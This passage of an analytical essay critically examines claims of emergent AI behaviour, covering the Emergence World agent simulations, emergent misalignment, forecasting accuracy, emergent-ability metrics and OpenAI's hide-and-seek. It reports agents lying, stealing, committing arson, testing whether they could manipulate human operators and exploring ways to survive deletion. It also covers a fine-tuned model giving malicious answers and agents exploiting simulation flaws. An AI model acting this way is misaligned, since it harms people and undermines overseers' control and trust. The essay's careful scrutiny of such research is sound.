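Some roles also encouraged such behaviour. The "conflict mediator" was instructed to create conflict, including through physical confrontation, and the "intel specialist" to take what it could. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. But a language model given text about its character being driven to revenge may continue it as a drama, in which setting a fire is a plausible next scene.

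The company has a strong reply to the charge of seeding. All five worlds had the same prompts, but the agents in the Claude world committed no crimes while those in the Gemini world committed hundreds, so the prompts alone cannot explain the difference. If repeat runs consistently show the same difference, that is good evidence that the models have different propensities under these conditions. It would still be weak evidence of how often either model would commit crimes in a job where the prompt didn't mention arson.

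Seeding undermines another of the company's claims more seriously. Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, says that agents showed an awareness of the simulation's limits that the company had not explicitly programmed. Its example is an agent called Mira, which started to test whether posts on the town's billboard could manipulate the human operators. But Mira's role was to run social experiments, spread strategic information and learn to engineer specific outcomes. The prompt also told every agent that it was an advanced AI agent and that there were secrets to uncover in Emergence World "and beyond". Experimenting on the operators therefore went only slightly beyond Mira's role and prompt.

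### How many runs there were, and what was counted

According to both the announcement and the paper, Emergence AI ran each configuration several times, and the numbers varied but the general character of each world did not. Neither gives the number of runs. All the published figures come from one "representative" run per world, and those are the only runs whose logs the company promised to release. Akkil and colleagues therefore make no statistical claims about which model is better.

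Outsiders thus have to trust the company that the general pattern recurred. They also have to trust its labels, since the researchers themselves assigned each world to a category such as "collapse" or "stable deliberative governance". They labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", which by the paper's definition requires an intact population, even though all ten agents had died. With categories this loose, two different runs could easily count as the same outcome.

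The crime figures need similar care. The table's second column gives the number of crimes Emergence AI announced. The third gives the number of actions a language model flagged when Akkil and colleagues had it check all 70,489 logged actions for violations.

| World | Crimes announced | Actions flagged | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 1,018 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 600 | 3 |
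| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 414 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 29 | 10 |

There are more flags than crimes because the flags include failed attempts, lies, and passages where an agent merely mentioned an offence. Akkil and colleagues rightly do not use them as the crime count. But the crime count for the mixed world is also uncertain. The announcement gives 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper attributes 28 fires to an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another. Akkil and colleagues say they count only punches, thefts and arson, yet one of the three violations they record for an agent called Kade was a threat.

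Totals also depend on how long the agents lived. The Gemini agents committed nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok agents, but they had 15 days, while the Grok world lasted about four. Both worlds averaged roughly four and a half crimes per agent per day. The paper's per-action crime rates are also similar, at 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok.

The number of survivors matters in the mixed world too. Crime there rose steeply and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues take as a sign that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the group had developed some restraint. But according to the announcement, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, and the loss of that many agents is enough to explain a fall in crime.

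### Who chose the excerpts

A long simulation produces far more text than anyone will read, so someone has to choose what to quote. The selection may mislead readers even if every quotation is accurate, just as reporting a striking run without mentioning the uneventful ones misleads them.

Akkil and colleagues audited 81 actions that their language model had flagged as deception, comparing each with the record of credits, votes and actions. They confirmed only 39 as lies. In most of these, agents claimed to have no credits left when they still had some. Another 11 were part of openly declared experiments by the agents that used spreading a falsehood as their method. Of the rest, 17 could not be checked and 14 had been flagged by mistake, including some truthful accusations of theft or arson against other agents.

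The 29 flags for confirmed lies in the Claude world came from only about six episodes, because an agent that told five others the same lie received five flags. The researchers found about 25 offers to buy votes in the Grok world alone, but only two completed trades and no completed bribes across all five worlds. Quoting only the offers could make the agents look thoroughly corrupt. The audit is probably the most careful part of the study, and it was possible only because the simulation kept a ledger that did not depend on what the agents said.

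Emergence had a commercial reason to prefer alarming excerpts. Tech Monitor reports that the company builds autonomous agents and orchestration systems for businesses, and that it thinks the study shows a need for guardrails based on formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software obeys given rules. The company's announcement also calls for "formally verified safety architectures". But none of the five worlds tested such an architecture against an ordinary one, so the experiment did not measure how well it would work. The commercial interest is a reason to rely more on the logs and prompts than on the highlights, but it does not make the logs false. The company also published its prompts, without which nobody could have noticed the seeding.

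News articles and incident monitors that repeat the announcement add no independent support for it. For example, OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) is an entry about the experiment in a monitor of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary.

Researchers have also had this trouble with animals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare 1970s attempts to teach apes language with current research on AI "scheming", a system's covert, strategic pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. They fault the ape research for attributing human traits too freely, relying too much on anecdotes and description, and lacking a strong theory. They urge people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

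In the most famous anecdote, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it, but she might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. To decide, one would need a list of all the pairs of signs she made, including the senseless ones, and check whether apt pairs occurred more often than chance would predict.

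A study of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, provided the missing control. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that Nim could form sentences, and at first believed he had succeeded. He then studied videotapes that showed the teachers as well as Nim. In 1979 Terrace and colleagues reported in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* that Nim's signs often repeated what his teacher had just signed. Notes that recorded only Nim's signs had hidden this. A screenshot of an agent's answer without its prompt likewise omits what the agent was responding to.

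Researchers who study AI agents are in a better position than Washoe's trainers. They can keep a complete record, search it for failures as well as successes, and restart the same agent from the same point. When a report leaves out the prompts or the other runs, someone usually decided not to include them.

### Motives that the description adds

In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain over a set of books, hats and balls. Each program had private values for the items and scored points for what it obtained. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), their paper on the experiment, describes how they first trained the programs to imitate negotiations between people and then to maximise their scores.

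According to the paper, when both programs kept learning from their conversations with each other, their messages drifted away from normal English. The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they let one program learn and kept the other fixed. Their conclusion lists more varied wording "without diverging from human language" as a task for later work. That summer, many newspapers instead reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm after they invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected publicly that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI.

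The drift was real, and it counts as emergent behaviour under the definition used here because nobody specified it. But the programs earned points for good deals and none for good English, which is enough to explain why their English got worse. The word "secret" adds the claim that the programs meant to keep people out, and "shut down" adds the claim that the researchers were afraid.

The newspapers paid less attention to a more interesting result, which was that the programs sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. The paper called this deceit. That word also implies a motive, but it has better support, because the researchers knew what each item was worth to the program and could see that its stated interest did not match that value. The programs first learned from human negotiations that contained a variety of tactics,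 so they may have copied this one rather than discovered it.

The secret language appeared again in September 2026, when Emergence AI released a sequel called Emergence World 2. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes eight worlds of ten agents that ran for up to 16 days. Seven worlds each used a single model, among them Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed them. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that this time the researchers also staged shocks, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Some agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Others explored ways of surviving deletion when they believed people might end the experiment. Because the researchers staged the shocks, the results are mainly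 evidence of how agents respond to an attack.

The agents developed new vocabulary without being told to. Agents in one world used the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times, as a reminder that the record preserved everyone's actions. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения* quotes an agent that wrote about a paper eating three cold hands and becoming more honest each time. "Cold hands" was the agents' name for independent reviewers, so the sentence apparently meant that three reviews had made the paper more accurate.

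According to The Insider, the company's report classed 40% of messages in the Gemini world as unintelligible, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world. Other language models made these judgements. They were instructed to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning, so the percentages don't measure how many messages human readers failed to understand. La Nación reported that the researchers themselves could not understand the messages, and gave higher figures that seem to be peaks rather than averages.

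The company's report cautions that shared jargon is not in itself a sign of deliberate concealment. La Nación's headline nevertheless says the agents invented a language to keep humans out, and the headline of Angelo (2026), *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, also attributes intent to the agents. Barkley does report that, according to the researchers, agents tried to conceal their activities, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. For example, one could tell some of the agents that people were reading their messages and see whether they used more jargon than the rest.

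Satya Nitta, the company's executive chairman, argues that people may be able to see a conversation without understanding it. This would make supervision harder even if the agents had no wish to hide anything. The published percentages do not measure how well people can read the messages, so they cannot establish whether this happened in Emergence World 2.

Explanations can go as far beyond the evidence as headlines do. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the company's view that the models in the first experiment turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But in the paper's extract from the Grok world, the first punches came within hours of the start, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. Slow change cannot explain those crimes, though it might explain later ones in other worlds.

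In its most important claim of this kind, the company suggests that safe agents can "learn" unsafe norms from their peers, because Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed world but none in their own. Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed world, committed all of these crimes. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

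Kade's offences look more like retaliation than a lesson learned from others. Kade committed three crimes in 4,122 actions in the mixed world, while an agent with the same role in the Claude world committed none in 1,826. At Kade's rate, an agent would complete 1,826 actions without a crime about a quarter of the time, and more often if crimes come in clusters, as Kade's did. The nine other agents in the Claude world were also peaceful, which makes luck a less plausible explanation. But nobody burned down their homes, so the experiment cannot show whether Kade had changed or would have reacted to the same provocation in the same way on the first day.

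### When one observation is enough

People who publish unrepeated observations can argue that some claims need only one case. In December 1938 Marjorie Courtenay-Latimer, who ran a small museum in South Africa, found a coelacanth in a fishing boat's catch. Scientists had thought coelacanths died out with the dinosaurs. The next specimen did not turn up until 1952, but one fish was enough to show that coelacanths had survived, although it could not show how many there were.

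A single episode can likewise establish that something is possible, if the record is good enough. Courtenay-Latimer had the body of a coelacanth, which other people could examine. The nearest equivalent in AI is a result that anyone can check without trusting the people who obtained it, such as a valid proof or a program that breaks into a computer. The next best evidence is a complete log that includes the prompts, while a screenshot is much weaker because it is hard to verify.

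The observation must also match the claim. The log of Kade's three actions establishes that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 can threaten and steal from another agent in this simulation. It does not establish that other agents' bad behaviour caused this, which would require a comparison. Emergence AI also reports that Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal, and calls this voluntary self-termination. A record of the vote can prove that Mira cast it, but whether the act was voluntary in any deeper sense is a matter of interpretation. Mira's diary does not settle the question, because an agent's account of its reasons is an uncertain guide to what produced the action.

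Luck matters less when the claim is that something is possible than when the claim is that a system has a capability. One lucky guess at a password is enough to show that a break-in can happen. But such a result is informative only if the possibility was in doubt beforehand. Even an authenticated Moltbook post about machine consciousness would show only that a language model can write one, which was already known.

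Summerfield and colleagues' warning about anecdotes therefore applies most strongly when someone infers a lasting trait, such as a disposition to scheme, from a single case. One case can only be a reason to investigate whether the trait exists. The next step is usually to run the system again with the suspicious hint removed from the prompt. This is easy with AI agents, but it may not stay easy for long. Akkil and colleagues note that anyone who wants to reproduce their experiment exactly depends on vendors to keep the same model versions available.

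## Checking whether the behaviour could have been predicted

Journalists often write that an episode "surprised researchers" without naming the researchers or reporting what they had expected. An assessor needs a record that predates the result to tell whether a prediction failed or nobody made one.

### Why memory is a poor record

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In an experiment published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that one outcome was the true one, then asked how likely each would have seemed without that knowledge. They rated that outcome as more likely than people who had been told no outcome did.

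People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the ones for events they believed had happened.

Hindsight bias makes an AI system's behaviour look less surprising than it was. Sceptics may then dismiss it too easily, and critics may blame a developer for missing something that nobody could have foreseen. Researchers can also exaggerate the surprise, since a result attracts more attention if they call it shocking. A dated prediction made beforehand guards against both errors.

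The prediction must be specific enough to fail. For the simulated market with five shops, "the agents may behave oddly" would fit almost any result. A researcher could instead predict a 15% chance that all five prices will be at least 10% above the competitive level on day 200 in at least half of the runs.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published a result they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally gave helpful and ethical answers, on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis.

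Evans told the podcast host Filan (2025) that the team found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. The model that wrote insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned, so Betley asked it open-ended questions to see whether it really was. Evans at first suspected that the fine-tuning had simply broken the model. Filan said he would not have thought to test for this.

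*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by another team, reports that the original team surveyed experts before publishing and that their answers showed the result was highly unexpected. Evans confirmed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. His team asked people to predict the result without telling them it had already been found, and they did not expect it. He also knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted it.

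This was a good way to measure surprise, because the respondents could not adjust their answers to fit the outcome. But Evans calls it "a little survey", and failing to predict something is different from thinking it very unlikely. A respondent who did not think of broad misalignment might still have given it a 10% chance if someone had listed it as a possible outcome.

The size of the effect depends on how the questions were chosen. The model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance, and about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because it often misbehaved on them. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that the headline results all relied on hand-picked test questions or similar choices, and that rates of 4 to 6% in another model were hardly notable.

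The objection is a good reason to prefer the 6% figure, but it barely weakens the finding. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples. A model fine-tuned on nearly the same requests, but answered with secure code, gave them only about 1 or 2% of the time. The effect also mostly disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance because they were taking a computer security class.

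There is now a plausible explanation, which is that fine-tuning changes the assistant character a language model plays in a chat. The model's original training text contains many characters who are malicious in general, but hardly any who are kind and honest about everything except Python code. A generally malicious assistant may therefore fit the new examples more easily. Evans offers this as an intuition and says that nobody fully understands the effect.

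Anyone who has just read that explanation may feel that the result was obvious, but hindsight bias would produce the same feeling. The explanation deserves credit for results that someone predicts from it before seeing them. Evans also suggests that weaker models showed less of the effect because they may not understand what is wrong with leaving a security hole unmentioned, but he already had those results when he suggested this.

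Later cases show whether people had learned from the first. Anthropic trains some models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it can measure what its systems could do without safeguards. According to Evans, some of these models turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which the company had neither intended nor realised. Emergent misalignment was already public knowledge when this came to light, so the discovery is better evidence about how Anthropic checked its internal models than about any new kind of behaviour.

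Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to a method of prediction. They recorded the internal activity that test questions produced in models before the narrow fine-tuning, and found that it could be used to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. A developer might use this to identify which questions to worry about, but only once someone suspects that the training could cause trouble.

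### The forecasters' record

Forecasts of test scores are better documented. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 in which experts predicted the best score on the hard section of a programming benchmark. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark, the best model scored 0% on that section without external tools. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set for the third quarter of 2025. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

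A reader commented below the article that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. Because the test is so small, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. However, the experts were forecasting the highest score, and they should have allowed for the fact that when many models take a short test, the highest score is usually partly due to luck.

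The miss fits a longer pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and experts in various fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. For three other benchmarks, superforecasters had put the probability of the scores that models achieved at between 7% and 20%, and experts at between 21% and 44%.

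If these four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would give them a joint probability about 65 times higher than the superforecasters' would. But all four depended on how fast AI improved, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than that. The two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-run questions as a whole. Both expected far more progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than took place, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than an algorithm that continued the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

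People who followed AI closely did better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The starting scores below include those of o3, an OpenAI model whose results came out around the time of the survey.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
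|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The same people underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by nearly half, forecasting $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. These results are too mixed to support a general claim that experts underestimate AI. Whether a score counts as a surprise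 depends on whose forecasts it is compared with, and forecasters who predict scores well may still predict their consequences badly.

Forecasts made since then have also dated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The research organisation METR measures task length by how long the task takes human experts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

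All these forecasts concern quantities that someone was already measuring. No list of benchmarks included the broad malice of a model trained on bad code, so even an excellent record on the questions in the table would be weak evidence that a forecaster could have foreseen it.

### Did abilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers have argued about predictability most in connection with the so-called emergent abilities of language models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Particular skills, however, could appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the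 time. The version with 13 billion scored 8%, and the one with 175 billion scored 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare the difference between loss and particular skills to weather forecasting, where a given day is harder to predict than the average over a season.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of abilities that it calls emergent, meaning that smaller models lacked them and larger ones had them, so nobody could predict them just by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3's developers misjudged one of these abilities. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and they suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural change they had proposed.

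In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps were a mirage created by the way researchers scored the tests. A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is k tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, the probability of success is

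P(all correct) = pᵏ.

For a ten-token answer, per-token accuracies (p) of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give scores of about 11%, 35% and 60%. For a thirty-token answer, they give about 0.1%, 4% and 21%. Steady improvement in per-token accuracy can therefore leave the score near zero for a long time before it rises sharply.

The same calculation makes GPT-3's arithmetic look less mysterious. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently of the others, a score of 8% means it gets 43% of digits right, and a score of 80% means it gets 93% right. That is still a large improvement, but the larger model had over thirteen times as many parameters, and the GPT-3 family had no size in between.

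Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the lack of partial credit explained the jumps. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved among small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where a model chooses from a few options rather than writing a long answer.

The critics can reply that multiple-choice marking is all or nothing too. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 24% and a wrong one 30%, so it chooses the wrong one and scores zero. A slightly larger model that gives the right option 28% and the wrong one 27% gets full marks, although the probability of the right answer has risen by only four percentage points. If many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size, the total score jumps.

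Du and colleagues tested this reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They rescored two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, with continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the other was the Brier score,

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)².

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gets 0.75, and one that puts 70% on the correct option and 10% on each of the rest gets 0.12. Neither measure depends on which option has the highest probability, so gradual progress should appear gradual. Yet both measures, like ordinary accuracy, began to improve markedly only once the model's loss had fallen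 below a certain threshold.

This is good evidence that some jumps still appear under a different metric. It also suggests a way to forecast them, since developers can predict the loss. But no one knows where the threshold is until someone has trained a model past it.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jumped together in small models, which is hard to explain by a single badly chosen metric. However, the measures include word length and changes in vocabulary, which are very different from useful skills. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

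A smooth performance curve may offer little reassurance. A password with nine of its ten characters correct does not open an account, so all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for someone worried about break-ins. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a related point, that the meaning of a metric depends on how it relates to mastery of the task as well as on its mathematical form. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail metric but rises steadily on a finer one. The answer does not change the security risk, because the model can open the account once it gets all ten characters right.

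The metric argument is most useful to forecasters. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power halves a model's error rate per token, from 40% to 20% to 10%. If every token must be correct, its scores on ten-token answers will be 0.6%, 11% and 35%. A forecaster who tracks the error rate can calculate the rise to 35%, which the first score alone gives little reason to expect.

In practice, mistakes often cluster in some answers and leave others wholly right, which makes the score higher than pᵏ. The forecaster also has to pick the right measure in advance, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs after others had published the jumps. Wei and colleagues admitted that their analysis of the loss did not let them predict the scale at which an ability would appear.

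### Predicting an ability before it appears

In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a method for predicting when an ability will emerge. They fine-tuned small models on tasks that those models could not yet do from a prompt alone. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in smaller models, and more fine-tuning data made it appear in even smaller ones. They measured this shift and extrapolated back towards no fine-tuning to estimate when the ability would appear without it. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power as the largest they had used for the prediction. That gives a developer some warning, but much less than the scaling laws for loss, which Wei and colleagues note have held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

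Chance limits how well such behaviour can be predicted. Training starts from random numbers and usually presents the data in a random order, and the *seed* that fixes these choices can affect what a model learns. Rosie Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on some tasks, training the same small model with different seeds produced one cluster of runs that learned the skill and another that did not. The proportion of successful runs changed gradually with scale.

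Suppose 10% of models trained at one size learn a skill, and 60% do at the next size up. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing the skill absent in the smaller and present in the larger, and could easily mistake this for a sudden leap. The forecast for the larger model should be a 60% chance of learning the skill, which the developer could check only by repeating the training. Evans says that the degree of emergent misalignment also varies between repeated training runs on the same data.

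Some forecasts of thresholds rest on very little data. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) ran 120 trials on four models to test whether they could combine facts from different parts of a set of documents. From some of these results, they estimated that the ability improves sharply at about 50 billion active parameters (those a model uses at each step). They fitted a curve with four adjustable constants to data from three model sizes, none above 13 billion, plus a single 70-billion-parameter result from other people's work. A close fit to so few sizes would mean little, and Steele and Katz rightly call the estimate highly speculative.

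David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that a claim of emergence needs evidence that a model has formed a more compact internal description of its task, rather than a jump in a score. On this view, researchers would try to forecast abilities by studying what happens inside models. Zhang and colleagues' result is modest evidence that this can work, because the internal activity they measured carried information about behaviour that had not yet appeared.

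### When the forecaster was at fault

Suppose a model's score on a coding test triples from one version to the next, surprising the developer's staff. If its errors per token had been falling along a trend that was easy to extrapolate, their surprise is mainly evidence about their forecasting. The new skill is still real and may still be dangerous, but the surprise is no extra reason to think the model has other undiscovered abilities. It is a reason to expect the same staff to be surprised again until they start tracking the errors.

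The result would be more worrying if several competent groups had recorded forecasts using different methods and all had missed it. Everyone would then be missing something about how such models develop, and it might affect other behaviour too. Emergent misalignment comes closest to this, although the only evidence that people failed to predict it is one small survey. The LiveCodeBench Pro result is much further from it, because the median expert did expect a score of 33%, but about five years later than it happened. A mistake about dates can still do harm if a company plans to have its safeguards ready in 2030.

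Before each large training run, developers could list every ability they can name and record how likely they think the model is to acquire each one, and how likely it is to do something important that isn't on the list. The last probability is hard to estimate, but developers can easily check their estimates over many runs by counting how often a model did something important that they hadn't listed.

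## Testing whether the behaviour shows a capability

A behaviour that nobody predicted can still have a dull explanation. The environment may have contained a flaw, a language model may have imitated something in its training text, or the system may have learned a narrow trick that works in only one setting. Researchers can separate these explanations from a general ability by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the behaviour survives. Six tests are especially useful:

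- *New seeds.* Run the experiment again with different random numbers. A behaviour that appears in one run out of fifty may be luck.
- *Repairs.* Fix the suspected flaw. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on the flaw.
- *Fewer cues.* Take out any seeding, and reword the task so that it no longer resembles a well-known text. A model that is reciting something familiar will often do worse.
- *Another model.* Put a different model in the same setting. If even weak models behave the same way, the setting probably explains more than the model does.
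- *A null model.* Build a simple process that lacks the supposed ability, such as one that acts at random, and see whether it produces the same result.
- *A new task.* Keep the trained system as it is and give it a different task that needs the same skill.

A behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, agents that exploit a flaw often do so with every random seed, so repeating the run cannot distinguish the exploit from a general skill.

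### OpenAI's hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), went through more of these tests than most. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated arena with walls, boxes and two ramps, and could grab objects or lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

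The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more frequent. They received no reward for touching boxes or ramps. At first they only ran and chased, but after about 25 million games the hiders began to push boxes together and lock them into forts. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building their forts.

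Baker and colleagues believed this fourth stage would be the last. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb on top of it and ride it to the fort, which the researchers called box surfing. In the sixth stage, the hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted the chasing and the forts but not the box surfing. OpenAI said it had not known that its environment supported some of these strategies.

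Box surfing relied on a quirk of the simulation that let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground. If the agent was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. Changing the program so that agents could push only against the ground would end surfing. The forts and the ordinary use of ramps did not need the quirk, so they should still appear after the change.

The main results come from three training runs with different seeds. Even if all three reached the final stage, the true success rate could be as low as 37%, since at that rate three runs in a row would succeed about 5% of the time. Changing the arena gave more information. With walls and random starting positions, all six stages appeared even with only one agent on each side. Without walls, teams of one reached only two stages, and larger teams reached four.

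Baker and colleagues also tried other games. In a simpler arena where nobody could lock the ramp, the hiders dragged it into their room before blocking the doors. In another game, where the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

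These variations are good evidence that the training method can produce tool use in many settings. But Baker and colleagues trained new agents for each game, so the results do not show that an agent trained on one game could use tools in another. To test this, they took agents trained on hide-and-seek and trained them further on five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents that started from random parameters and with agents previously rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations.

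| New task | What the agent had to do | How agents trained on hide-and-seek did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move out of sight and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the explorers |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both other groups |
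| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents with random settings, but learned slightly more slowly |

The hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games, yet this practice gave no advantage in building a shelter around something else. Agents saved at different stages of training give further evidence that the skill was narrow. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as agents from later stages. But on "lock and return", scores rose with every stage, and last-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage ones. Hide-and-seek therefore seems to have improved the agents' memory for places more than any general ability to build.

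OpenAI's explanation is that the agents had a latent skill at moving objects precisely but could not use it in other contexts after only a little further training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skill was entangled with everything else the agents had learned. They had also replaced the last layer of each agent's network before the new training, which may have made an existing skill harder to elicit. The poor results therefore do not prove that the skill was absent. But without a test in which the agents do build well elsewhere, the evidence supports only an ability to build forts in games much like the original, including games with slightly more hiders, boxes or ramps than the agents had met in training.

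### When finding an exploit is an ability

Box surfing was one of several exploits. According to Packt Hub, hiders also learned to remove ramps from the arena by abusing how the simulation handled contact between objects, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, a hider would in rare cases take a box and run away with it endlessly.

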